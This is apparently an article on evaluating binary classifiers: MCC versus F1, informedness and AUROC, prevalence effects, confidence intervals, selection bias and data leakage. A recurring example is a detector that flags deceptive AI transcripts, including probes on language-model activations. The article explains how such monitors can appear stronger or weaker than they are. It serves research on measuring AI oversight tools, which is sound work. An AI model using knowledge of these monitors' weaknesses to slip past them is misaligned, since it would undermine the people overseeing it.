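The classifier that misses half the positives has an MCC of 0.69, more than twice the 0.30 of the one that misses none. Its errors do the least total harm of the three classifiers if a missed positive is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm, but above that ratio the classifier that misses none does the least harm. A team screening for rare but dangerous deception could easily be above that ratio, and choosing by MCC would then give it the worst detector of the three.

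The effect is harder to defend among very weak classifiers. On the same 1,000 items, a classifier that flags 910 has an MCC of 0.10, and one that flags 510 has an MCC of 0.06. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.55, and the one that flags 910 has slightly lower precision. Only a tenth of the items are positive, so flagging 910 of them does not justify a higher score.

When positives are rare, MCC is also closer to F1 than its advocates' examples suggest. Chicco and Jurman show that as the number of true negatives grows and the other three counts stay fixed, MCC approaches √(precision × recall), the geometric mean of the two rates that F1 combines. The detector, at one positive in ten, already has an MCC of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.59. Gösgens and colleagues compared six alarm thresholds for a rain forecast at Yandex, the Russian technology company, over 12 days. Accuracy and balanced accuracy gave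 conflicting rankings in 96.5 percent of the comparisons, while MCC and F1 did so in 3.4 percent. A team that already reports F1 for a rare positive class will therefore often reach the same ranking with MCC, although MCC is easier to read because its score for guessing is fixed at zero.

Opitz also objects that MCC is not monotonic, so making more errors can raise it. Gösgens and colleagues give an example with nine items in three classes. Seven items belong to one class, and the classifier gets just one of them right, along with the single item in each of the other classes. If it gets the seventh item in the large class wrong too, its MCC rises from 0.40 to 0.41. But they show that with two classes, correcting an error always raises the MCC, provided that both classes occur in the labels and in the predictions. The objection would therefore apply to the three-way thermal comfort models,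 but not to a detector that either flags a transcript or doesn't.

The remaining serious objection to MCC on a skewed test set concerns the costs of errors. Ferrer (2025) raises it again in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, and *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) also recommends expected cost over MCC and F1. But someone has to choose the costs, and a reader who disagrees with them needs a different number. Reporting the four confusion-matrix counts lets that reader calculate it, whichever summary score comes first.

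### Judging automatic program repairs

In March 2026, Williams, Avraam and colleagues tried MCC on real, skewed data. Their paper, *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, tested software that judges automatically generated program repairs. A repair tool proposes patches for a bug and keeps those that pass the program's tests. Many of the patches it keeps don't fix the bug, and these are called overfitting patches. A detection tool tries to identify the correct patches, which are the positive class here.

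Earlier studies had often pooled patches from different sources or added human-written ones to balance the classes. Williams and colleagues wanted the mix of correct and incorrect patches that a developer would face. Their larger dataset has 819 patches from ten traditional repair tools, of which 129 are correct. The smaller has 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, a repair tool based on a language model, of which 63 are correct. They planned to test six detection tools but dropped one from the main comparison after it crashed on more than half of the larger dataset.

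They chose MCC because a tool can get high accuracy and specificity by rejecting nearly every patch, which would leave the developer with a few patches that are probably wrong. Their baseline is a guesser that ignores the patch and labels it overfitting with a fixed probability, from 50 to 100 percent. On the larger dataset, the guesser's accuracy reaches 0.84 when it rejects every patch, while the best tool, LLM4PatchCorrect, reaches 0.80. The guesser's MCC is zero at every setting, so LLM4PatchCorrect (0.30), Invalidator (0.21) and FIXCHECK (0.13) all do better than guessing by this measure. The other two tools, named after their first authors, Tian and Yang, score close to zero. On the smaller dataset, no tool's MCC is significantly above zero.

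Invalidator looks better on the smaller dataset when measured by F1. Its score is 0.53, higher than the guesser's at every setting. But the guesser never accepts more than half of the patches, and accepting all 170 would give an F1 of 0.54.

Williams and colleagues follow Chicco and Jurman in replacing each empty cell's zero with 10⁻¹². This gives constant rules a score of practically zero, as intended, but it gives the wrong score when three cells are empty. If a bug has only overfitting patches and a tool rejects them all, the formula gives 0.5, where Chicco and Jurman would assign 1. The pooled scores are unaffected, but the team also calculated an MCC for each bug separately, and 63 of the 92 bugs in the larger dataset had patches of only one kind. LLM4PatchCorrect's median MCC per bug was 0.50, which probably results from the substitution and understates how often the tool was completely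 right about a bug.

Of the two leading tools, LLM4PatchCorrect finds 45 percent of the correct patches and rejects 87 percent of the overfitting ones, while Invalidator finds 92 percent and rejects 35 percent. Their informedness is similar, at 0.32 and 0.27, and Invalidator's MCC is lower partly because its predictions are split more evenly between the two classes. Invalidator is the better choice if losing a correct patch is more than about six times as bad as reviewing an overfitting one.

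Williams and colleagues also asked how many patches a developer would have to inspect to find a correct one. They compared each tool with picking patches at random until the chance of having seen a correct one reaches 95 percent. The results cover the 45 bugs in the larger dataset that have at least one correct patch:

| Method | MCC, all patches | Mean patches inspected | Bugs where random picking does as well or better |
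|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 0.30 | 10.4 | 34 (76%) |
| Invalidator | 0.21 | 8.6 | 37 (82%) |
| FIXCHECK | 0.13 | 11.3 | 43 (96%) |
| Tian | near 0 | 11.3 | 38 (84%) |
| Yang | near 0 | 8.5 | 32 (71%) |
| Random picking | – | 9.0 | – |

The last column makes the tools look slightly worse than they are. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch is correct, so one random pick is enough and no tool could do better than tie. On the other 29 bugs, random picking does at least as well as Yang's tool on 16 and at least as well as FIXCHECK on 27. Each tool's count also assumes that the developer looks at every wrongly accepted patch before reaching a correct one.

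A developer using the tool with the highest MCC would have to inspect more patches on average than one picking at random, while Yang's tool, with an MCC near zero, would require the fewest inspections. The MCC is calculated over all the patches together, but a developer needs one correct patch for each bug. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs, so the developer would have to go through all the patches for each of those bugs.

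## Comparing datasets with different class proportions

Researchers often choose the MCC because one class in their data is much rarer than the other. *HoarePrompt* (2025), a study of software that checks whether programs are correct, makes it the primary metric because it "remains informative even under class imbalance". *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation* uses it to evaluate models that predict whether a chemical compound is biologically active, on both internal test folds and an independent validation set. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, calls the MCC robust. It lists precision, negative predictive value, accuracy and F1 as scores that depend on prevalence, but omits the MCC, which also depends on prevalence.

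On a single skewed test set, a classifier that ignores its input gets an MCC of about zero, which is what these researchers want. But people also compare scores between test sets, for example when they try a detector on data from a second source or choose between two published detectors. The MCC is poorly suited to these comparisons because it can change when only the class proportions do.

### Why the MCC moves with prevalence

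Write p for the prevalence and f for the share of items that the detector flags. The flagged items are the positives it catches plus its false alarms:

f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

As a correlation, the MCC is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Substituting for f, the covariance of labels and flags is:

p × sensitivity − p × f = p(1 − p)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

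The standard deviations are √(p(1 − p)) and √(f(1 − f)), so one factor of √(p(1 − p)) cancels and leaves:

MCC = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × √(p(1 − p) / (f(1 − f)))

This is the formula Ferrer used to compare classifiers on one test set, where p is the same for all of them. Between test sets p changes, and f changes with it. The detector of deceptive transcripts has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. If those rates hold everywhere, its scores at three prevalences are:

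| Score | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, f | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.107 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| MCC | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Informedness | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The MCC drops by two thirds because of false alarms, even though the detector flags the same share of each kind of transcript as before. As deceptive transcripts become rarer, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero, but the detector still flags a tenth of the honest ones, so f never falls below 0.1. At a prevalence of 0.01, it flags more than ten times as many transcripts as there are deceptive ones, and the two columns of 0s and 1s correlate only weakly. A detector with the same sensitivity and no false alarms would have an MCC of 0.82 at a prevalence of 0.5 and 0.89 at 0.01.

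Skew in the other direction also lowers the score. The example detector's MCC peaks at 0.71 when 43 percent of transcripts are deceptive and falls to 0.47 when 90 percent are.

Baygin and colleagues ran the same kind of check on 22 scores, keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed and lowering the prevalence from 0.1 to 0.01. Eleven scores changed, including the MCC. Balanced accuracy and informedness were among the eleven that didn't.

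### A model that gets worse while its MCC rises

Real datasets rarely differ in prevalence alone, so the effect of prevalence on a score can hide a real change in performance or even make it look reversed. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) gives a synthetic example from chemistry, where models predict properties such as toxicity from a compound's structure. A model is tested on an internal dataset of 1,000 compounds, 60 percent of them positive, and then on an external dataset of 2,000, 90 percent of them positive. Sensitivity and specificity are both lower on the external data, as expected with unfamiliar compounds, but MCC, accuracy and precision are all higher. Anyone who looked only at those three scores would conclude that the model had improved. MCC can rise in this way when a model catches nearly all the positives but raises many false alarms, because its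 MCC then peaks at a prevalence well above one half.

In a second example from Guesné and colleagues, the MCC falls although the model does better. Its developers stop using it on compounds outside its applicability domain, the range of compounds for which they trust its predictions. That removes half of a 2,000-compound test set:

| | All 2,000 compounds | 1,000 inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
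| Prevalence | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Informedness | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| MCC | 0.520 | 0.377 |

The restriction worked, raising sensitivity from 0.68 to 0.71 and specificity from 0.85 to 0.89. Judged by the MCC alone, however, it seems to have done serious damage, because the MCC fell from 0.520 to 0.377. The MCC fell because the square-root factor in its formula is 0.98 at the lower prevalence but only 0.63 at the higher one, a drop that outweighs the gain in informedness.

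The examples show that such reversals can happen even when the rarer class is more common than one in a thousand, but because the data are invented, they can't show how often. Guesné and colleagues expect the problem wherever prevalence varies, such as when data are collected over time or when researchers split a collection into clusters of similar compounds and test on each separately.

### Setting the prevalence to one half

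Their remedy is to calculate what the MCC would have been if the classes had been equally common. With p = 0.5, the share flagged is (1 + sensitivity − specificity)/2. Writing d for sensitivity − specificity, f(1 − f) becomes (1 − d²)/4, and p(1 − p) is 1/4. The quarters cancel, so

balanced MCC = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) / √(1 − (sensitivity − specificity)²)

The formula for the balanced MCC does not include prevalence. In the applicability-domain example, the balanced MCC rises from 0.538 to 0.610, in agreement with the two rates. The detector of deceptive transcripts has a balanced MCC of 0.70 on every dataset where its rates stay the same.

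Ordinary accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the class proportions. Setting the prevalence to 0.5 makes the weights equal and gives balanced accuracy. Informedness is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is also the numerator of the balanced MCC, and informedness and the balanced MCC are equal when sensitivity equals specificity and close when those rates are similar.

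Informedness and balanced MCC can rank detectors differently when sensitivity and specificity are far apart. A detector that catches every positive but wrongly flags half the negatives has an informedness of 0.50 and a balanced MCC of 0.58. Another detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.78 scores 0.56 on both measures, so it ranks higher on informedness but lower on balanced MCC. The first detector's balanced MCC is higher because the formula divides by a smaller number when the two rates are far apart, and it is hard to see why that should count in a detector's favour. Informedness and balanced accuracy are simpler ways to remove prevalence from a comparison. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists comparison across datasets as an advantage of balanced accuracy and a weakness of the MCC.

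Readers can't work out both sensitivity and specificity from a single number, though. If a report gives both rates, they can tell whether the classifier produced more misses or more false alarms on a second dataset, and can calculate any of these scores.

### AUROC and the threshold

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence either, because it compares random positives with random negatives, however many of each there are. Van Calster and colleagues argue that it measures how well a model's outputs separate the classes and shouldn't be read as a measure of precision or usefulness. They therefore see no grounds for some researchers' criticism that AUROC is misleading on skewed data because it can be high while precision is low. The area under the precision-recall curve, which critics of AUROC often recommend instead, depends on prevalence, so it has the same drawback as the MCC in comparisons between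 datasets.

Unlike informedness, AUROC is also unaffected by where a developer puts the threshold. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) shows how much this can matter. Li started with records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 45 percent of whom reoffended, and varied the prevalence from 0.08 to 0.83 by repeatedly swapping 30 people of one class for 30 of the other. At each of more than 150 steps, Li trained five standard models to predict reoffending and ranked them, along with a random guesser, on 18 metrics.

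AUROC stayed almost flat as prevalence changed, but balanced accuracy and informedness varied, even though neither has prevalence in its formula. Li retrained the models at each prevalence and always flagged people whose estimated probability exceeded 0.5. Where few people in the training data reoffend, few estimates get that high, so at a prevalence of 0.08 the models flagged almost nobody and sensitivity was close to zero. The change in informedness reflected a real change in the models' error rates. A developer who sees informedness collapse on a new dataset while AUROC holds should look at the threshold first.

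AUROC also gave the steadiest rankings. The variance of a trained model's rank across the steps ranged from 0.11 to 0.42 for AUROC, 0.59 to 1.25 for the MCC, 0.60 to 1.31 for balanced accuracy, and 1.26 to 2.21 for F1. Li calls the MCC the second most consistent metric, but accuracy had a lower variance than the MCC for four of the five models. Accuracy is a poor guide on skewed data, so steady rankings alone are weak evidence that a metric is good. Li also used only one dataset, resampled many times.

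### What the MCC's advocates recommend

The best-known defenders of the MCC agree that it is the wrong score for this purpose. Chicco and colleagues, whose 2021 paper recommends it over balanced accuracy and informedness by default, make an exception for comparing classifiers tested on different datasets. They imagine two publications about the same disease:

| Classifier | Prevalence in its dataset | Sensitivity | Specificity | Informedness | MCC |
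|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

A reader who compared the MCCs would pick A, although B makes fewer errors on both sick and healthy people. If both were tested on the balanced dataset, B would score 0.60 and A 0.40. On the skewed one, B would score 0.31 and A 0.19. Chicco and colleagues advise using informedness when the classifiers can't be tested on the same dataset.

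They make a second exception for judging how close a classifier is to guessing. In one of their examples, a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95 on data where one person in a thousand is sick. Its MCC of 0.14 makes it look weak, but its informedness is 0.94.

These exceptions seem to be less widely known than the recommendation. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?*, observe that the papers promoting the MCC are more nuanced than their titles, but that the titles caught people's attention. They also found that a common description of the MCC, as a balanced measure that works even when the classes are of very different sizes, appears to come from Wikipedia editors and not from the MCC's peer-reviewed advocates.

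The MCC still has an advantage over accuracy and F1 in comparisons between datasets. A guesser's MCC averages zero at any prevalence, whereas the accuracy and F1 of the trivial rules change with prevalence. An MCC of 0.23 therefore indicates some association between flags and labels even if the reader doesn't know the prevalence, provided the test set is large enough to rule out luck. A perfect detector scores 1 at any prevalence, but the values between 0 and 1, where nearly all real detectors score, have no fixed meaning.

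### When prevalence should count

A score that ignores prevalence doesn't show what share of a detector's flags will be right, which its users need to know. Suppose a company runs the example detector on 10,000 transcripts a month, of which 1 percent are deceptive. The detector catches 80 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 7 percent of its flags are right. If half the transcripts were deceptive, it would raise 4,500 flags and 89 percent would be right. Informedness is 0.70 in both cases, but most of the transcripts flagged for review would be honest in the first case and deceptive in the second.

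Whether to use the detector can depend on the prevalence. If the company is willing to check up to nine false alarms for each deception it catches, the detector is clearly worth running at a prevalence of 0.1, where it produces about one false alarm per catch, but not at 0.01, where it produces more than twelve.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit for such decisions. It is the share of items that are true positives, minus the share that are false positives weighted by how much harm each one does. The highest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, so some researchers divide by the prevalence to compare populations. Decision scientists object that this discards part of what makes a tool useful. The division makes it easier to see which model is better at its task, but harder to see how much good a model would do in a particular place.

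The MCC does respond to false alarms, and its low value at a prevalence of 0.01 fairly reflects how unreliable the positive predictions are. In the example with one sick person in a thousand, only 2 percent of those who test positive are sick. Chicco and colleagues point out that the test might still be worth having, because a negative result makes illness extremely unlikely and a positive one can lead to a further test. A doctor could learn both of these things from precision and negative predictive value, but not from an MCC of 0.14.

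For any of these figures to be useful, they have to reflect the prevalence where the detector will operate, and the prevalence in a test set is often an accident. Chicco and colleagues describe medical datasets in which doctors contribute the patients they happen to have treated, along with a group of healthy controls. The size of the control group then fixes the prevalence. Datasets of deceptive transcripts work similarly if a team decides how many of each kind to generate. In such cases the MCC and precision calculated on the test set describe neither the detector nor its future use. It is better to take sensitivity and specificity from the test set and a realistic p from elsewhere:

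precision = p × sensitivity / f

where f comes from the formula given earlier. If nobody knows the real prevalence, which is likely for deception by AI systems, a team can at least calculate the precision for a range of plausible values.

### Whether sensitivity and specificity carry over

Balanced MCC, balanced accuracy, informedness and the precision formula all depend on the assumption that a detector's sensitivity and specificity would be the same on a dataset with a different class mix. This must be true if the second dataset contains the same kinds of positives and negatives in different amounts, the labels are correct, and the detector and its threshold don't change. Li's models did not meet the last condition because they were retrained, and the other two conditions are harder to check.

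Wrong labels make even informedness depend on prevalence. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulates a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, and labels that are correct for 90 percent of each class. With 100 positives among 1,000 items, 10 positives are labelled negative and 90 negatives are labelled positive. Half of the 180 items labelled positive are therefore actually negative. If the classifier's errors are independent of the labelling errors, it flags 72 of the 90 actual positives in this group and 18 of the 90 negatives. Its apparent sensitivity is then 90/180, or 0.50, and its apparent specificity is 0.79.

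The apparent informedness is thus 0.29, when the true value is 0.60. With equal classes and the same classifier and label quality, the apparent value would be 0.48. The two scores differ greatly even though informedness supposedly doesn't depend on prevalence. This happens because a larger share of the items labelled positive are mistakes when positives are rarer.

Labelling errors can also raise the scores if the classifier tends to make the same mistakes. When Foody's example includes shared errors, the classifier flags all 90 of the mislabelled negatives, and each of these false alarms counts as a success. Informedness then appears to be 0.83, and precision 0.65 instead of the true 0.31. In the most extreme simulation, a classifier no better than a coin toss reaches an apparent MCC of 0.65 when 30 percent of the labels are wrong on the same cases as its answers. Few real cases will be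 so bad, but shared errors are plausible whenever the labels and the classifier draw on the same evidence. For example, if a language model labels transcripts as deceptive because they sound evasive, a detector of evasive wording would appear to be excellent at detecting deception.

If researchers know how often the labels are wrong, and the label errors are independent of the classifier's, they can calculate the true rates with simple equations. Foody notes that errors shared by the labels and the classifier are harder to correct for.

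Even with perfect labels, a different mix of cases changes sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the detector catches 95 percent of blatant deceptions and 50 percent of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 0.80 on a dataset where two thirds of the deceptions are blatant, but 0.65 where only one third are. Correcting for prevalence won't remove this difference, which can occur even when both datasets have the same prevalence. Specificity also depends on how many honest transcripts look suspicious, and a shortcut feature that separates the classes in one dataset may be missing from another.

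Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* traces the first report to Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978, who observed that sensitivity and specificity could differ with the severity and location of a disease. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* explains that these rates vary between populations because most tests apply a cut-off to a continuous quantity, so the result depends on how far people are from the cut-off, and because some populations have more severe cases than others. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes that specificity also varies with the other conditions that people without the disease have, since some of these can affect the test.

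The differences can be large. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among people with systolic blood pressure of 140 or below, those with the disease were 17 times as likely to test positive as those without it, compared with 3.8 times among people with higher blood pressure. The article also cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. Pooled specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percent for each percentage point of added prevalence. The drop would be small between two similar clinics, but it could be 4 to 20 points between datasets with prevalences of 10 and 50 percent.

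A difference in informedness between datasets is therefore only a reason to check what else differs between them. To find out which of two detectors is better, it is safer to run both on the same items, so that the prevalence, mix of cases and labels are the same for both. Even then, labelling errors can favour a detector that makes the same errors.

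## How small test sets mislead

When a test set is small, one detector can outscore another by chance, even in a fair comparison that runs both on the same items. A different sample from the same source would give somewhat different scores. On skewed data, how much the scores vary between samples depends heavily on how many items the rarer class has.

### Twenty deceptive transcripts

The detector in the running example caught 16 of the 20 deceptive transcripts, a sensitivity of 0.80. A detector that catches 65 percent of deceptive transcripts in the long run would catch 16 or more on 12 percent of test sets this size, and one that catches 90 percent would catch 16 or fewer on 13 percent of them.

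The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, puts limits on the plausible long-run rates. If s is the observed share, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 (for 95 percent confidence), the limits are:

(s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for a sensitivity of 16 out of 20 is 0.58 to 0.92. For a specificity of 162 out of 180, it is 0.85 to 0.94, about a quarter as wide.

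Collecting more honest transcripts would not narrow the interval for sensitivity, and it would barely help balanced accuracy, because the 20 deceptive transcripts account for 94 percent of that score's sampling variance. The team needs four times as many deceptive transcripts to halve the interval for sensitivity. Catching 64 out of 80 would give an interval of 0.70 to 0.87.

A perfect result is uncertain too. Lovell and colleagues discuss a drug-purity classifier that caught all 26 positives in its test set. They use a Bayesian model in which every sensitivity is equally likely at first. After those 26 successes, any sensitivity from 0.8 to 1 on further items is still plausible under the model.

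The Wilson formula assumes the items are independent. Suppose the 20 deceptive transcripts came from only five prompts, four from each, and the detector caught all the transcripts from four prompts and none from the fifth. The team would then effectively have four successes in five tries, and the interval would be 0.38 to 0.96.

### A confidence interval for the MCC

Uncertainty about sensitivity or specificity carries over to the MCC. With specificity at 0.90 and prevalence at 0.10, raising sensitivity from 0.58 to 0.92 raises the MCC from 0.41 to 0.64. With sensitivity at 0.80 and the same prevalence, raising specificity from 0.85 to 0.94 raises the MCC from 0.47 to 0.65. Specificity has a large effect despite its narrow interval because honest transcripts are so common that a false alarm rate only a few percentage points higher adds many false flags.

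Itaya and colleagues compare two ways of turning the four counts into an interval. The simple method estimates the standard error of the MCC from the shares in the four cells, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For the detector, the standard error is 0.081 and the interval is 0.40 to 0.72. But the MCC can't exceed 1, so when it is high, its errors are lopsided. The second method therefore first applies Fisher's z transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1:

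z = ½ ln((1 + MCC) / (1 − MCC))

It calculates the interval on the stretched scale and converts the limits back. For the detector, they are 0.38 and 0.70.

In simulations with a prevalence of 0.1, Itaya and colleagues drew a million test sets for each setting and counted how often the 95 percent interval contained the true MCC:

| True MCC | Test items | Simple method | Fisher's z |
|---|---|---|---|
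| 0.4 | 50 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 85.8% | 94.1% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 90.6% | 96.0% |

Fisher's method is clearly better, but it fails when the observed MCC is exactly 1, and the simulations exclude those cases. With 50 items, only about five of them positive, a classifier with a true MCC of 0.8 got a perfect MCC of 1 on about a tenth of all test sets.

The textbook formula for ordinary correlations, which sets the variance on the transformed scale to 1/(n − 3), is a bad substitute. It assumes normally distributed data. At a true MCC of 0.8, its intervals contained the true value only 58 percent of the time, even with 10,000 items.

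Comparing two detectors on the same test set takes more information than their separate confusion matrices provide. Detectors tend to fail on the same hard items, and the uncertainty of the difference depends on how often they are wrong together. Itaya and colleagues faced this problem when they re-examined a program that identifies enhancers, stretches of DNA that boost gene activity. Its developers had tested it on 200 enhancers and 200 other sequences and called its performance promising compared with three earlier programs. Itaya and colleagues tried the possible amounts of overlap between the programs' errors. No amount made the difference in MCC statistically significant for one earlier program, and almost none did for the other two.

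Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, extend these intervals to three or more classes. They also warn that one version of the "micro-averaged" MCC is only a rescaled accuracy. With three classes, a classifier that always predicts the same class would score 0.55 on it if that class made up 70 percent of the data.

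### The best of fifty guessers

The intervals above cover only the case where the team tests one detector once. Usually the team tries many versions and picks the one with the highest test score, which biases that score upward.

Suppose fifty classifiers each guess the labels of the same 40 items, half of them positive. Each gets 20 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. A single guesser gets 27 or more right about once in 52 tries. With fifty guessers, the chance that at least one does is 62 percent, and the best of them gets 27 right on average, an accuracy of 0.68. A reader who sees only the best score will calculate that a guesser would do that well only 2 percent of the time.

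A larger test set shrinks the effect. The best of fifty guessers would average about 0.56 on 400 balanced items and 0.52 on 4,000. Skew enlarges the effect, because guessers' balanced accuracy varies as much on the 200 transcripts in the example as it would on 72 balanced ones. The best of fifty guessers would score about 0.63 on those 200 transcripts.

Few teams knowingly test fifty guessers, but ordinary development can amount to the same thing:

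- **Layers.** A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model. The model processes text in a stack of layers, often dozens, and a team may train a probe on each and report the best. Neighbouring layers give similar probes, so fifty layers offer fewer than fifty independent chances, but more than one.
- **Thresholds.** If a detector's scores are pure noise, choosing the best cut-off for 20 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts still gives an average accuracy of 0.59.
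- **Features.** With hundreds of candidate features, some will match the test labels by luck, and a team that chooses features using those labels will keep them.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this kind of selection on samples of different sizes drawn from a few hundred real datasets. The figures show how much the AUROC rose on average when the test score determined the choice:

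| Items | Best of several model settings | Best of ten random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 |

The first column measures the gain over a setting picked at random, so part of it is real, because some settings are better than others. Roth estimates that these differences account for most of the 0.039 gain at 10,000 items but almost none of the gain at 50. Random seeds change only the chance elements of training, so all of their gain is luck. It is less clear at what size that gain disappears. It fell from 0.059 at 2,000 items to 0.007 at 5,000, but sampling noise should have shrunk by only about a third, and the larger samples came from a different group of datasets.

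Selection can also happen between studies, if researchers write up the small studies that scored well by chance and leave out the rest. According to *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, small brain-imaging studies in psychiatry have reported accuracies as high as 95 percent, while large studies of the same diagnostic question get about 60 to 65 percent. Leakage probably also contributes to that gap.

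### Nested cross-validation

A team with plenty of data can make its choices on a separate set and use the test set once. With 20 deceptive transcripts, splitting the data three ways would leave about seven in each part.

Even a single two-way split is unreliable on small data. In a 2024 *PLOS ONE* study, *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification*, Steinert, Ruf and colleagues randomly split a dataset of 569 breast tissue samples five times, and the same method's accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. An earlier paper had used a single split of these data to compare five algorithms, whose accuracies differed by less, from 0.94 to 0.97.

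Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently. It divides the items into, say, ten folds, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and rotates until every item has served as a test item once. But if the team runs it for fifty versions and reports the best, it is back to the fifty guessers. Nested cross-validation puts the choice inside the training data:

1. Set aside one of ten outer folds.
2. Run a separate cross-validation within the other nine, try every combination of features, layer, threshold and settings, and pick the best.
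3. Retrain with that combination on all nine folds and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Do the same for each outer fold and average the ten scores.

If all fifty candidates guess at random, one will look good in step 2 but be right only about half the time in step 3. The winning combination may differ from fold to fold, so the average measures the whole procedure, including the selection, rather than one finished detector. The procedure no longer protects against inflated scores if the team changes the list of candidates after seeing the result and runs everything again.

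Confidence intervals from cross-validation are often too narrow. A common method divides the standard deviation of five fold scores by √5 and multiplies by 1.96, which treats the folds as independent even though their training sets overlap. In Roth's tests, these nominal 95 percent intervals contained the reference AUROC only 55 percent of the time. Omitting the division by √5 raised this to 87 percent. Roth's reference was an estimate from the other half of each dataset, so even a perfect interval would have contained it only about 83 percent of the time. Compared with that figure, the usual interval is still far too narrow, but the wider one may be about right.

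### Leakage between training and test

Nested cross-validation works only if the items set aside are new to the classifier. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers that had documented leakage in 294 studies across 17 fields. The latest version of their list (May 2024), on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, has 41 papers from 30 fields, covering 648 affected studies. One review on the list found problems in 21 of 24 medical studies, and another found them in 156 of 171 legal studies.

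Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. But they define leakage broadly, including test sets that do not represent the population of interest. Their list collects known problems, so it can't show what share of all studies have them.

Test scores can be inflated when examples from the same person or template appear in both the training and test sets. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* cites an experiment on brain scans, each made up of many image slices. Accuracy was 94 percent when the researchers split the slices at random between the two sets, but 66 percent when they kept all of each person's slices in the same set. With the random split, the model could identify people from the training set and reproduce their diagnoses.

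*Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* examined 95 articles on detecting schizophrenia from electrical recordings of the brain. It identified 41 that leaked information through how they split their data and 34 that leaked it through feature selection. The median best accuracy was 97 percent in analyses with leakage and 86 percent in those without, but these were different studies, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

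Lie detection datasets often repeat the same statement across transcripts. In the audit case study, each statement appears in several. A random split would put the same statement in both the training and test sets, so a team should keep all transcripts about one statement in the same fold.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, copied a fifth of the test items into the training data of eight datasets. This raised AUROC by 0.015 on average. It rose by 0.026 for random forests, which can memorise individual items, and by 0.007 for logistic regression, which mostly can't.

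The effect is harder to measure in a published benchmark. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) reports on a model that answers questions about scanned tissue slides, some of which came from cases in its training data. On microscopy questions, the model got 71.8 percent right for leaked cases and 64.3 percent for clean ones. But only 14 of these questions were about clean cases, so one more correct answer would have raised the clean score to 71.4 percent.

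Researchers often balance a skewed dataset by oversampling, or copying items from the rarer class, but doing this before setting aside the test set can inflate scores. Suppose a team repeats each of its 20 deceptive transcripts until it has nine of each, 180 in total, and then sets aside a random fifth for testing. Almost every deceptive test item will have an identical copy in the training set. A lookup table that flags only transcripts labelled deceptive in the training set would score close to 100 percent. Splitting the data first and copying items only within the training set avoids this problem.

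Roth found that oversampling raised AUROC by 0.247 with 50 items and by 0.069 with 2,000. The paper is inconsistent about whether copies of the same item appeared in both the training and test sets, but such a large gain is hard to explain otherwise.

Selecting features or doing other preparation before splitting the data can inflate scores. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset and kept the 25 columns most strongly related to the labels. Choosing those columns using all the labels, instead of only the training labels, raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and by about 0.05 on two of the smallest datasets. Roth found almost no effect when there were few features, but gains of up to 0.10 when there were about as many features as items. A probe that reads thousands of activation values from 200 transcripts has far more features than items.

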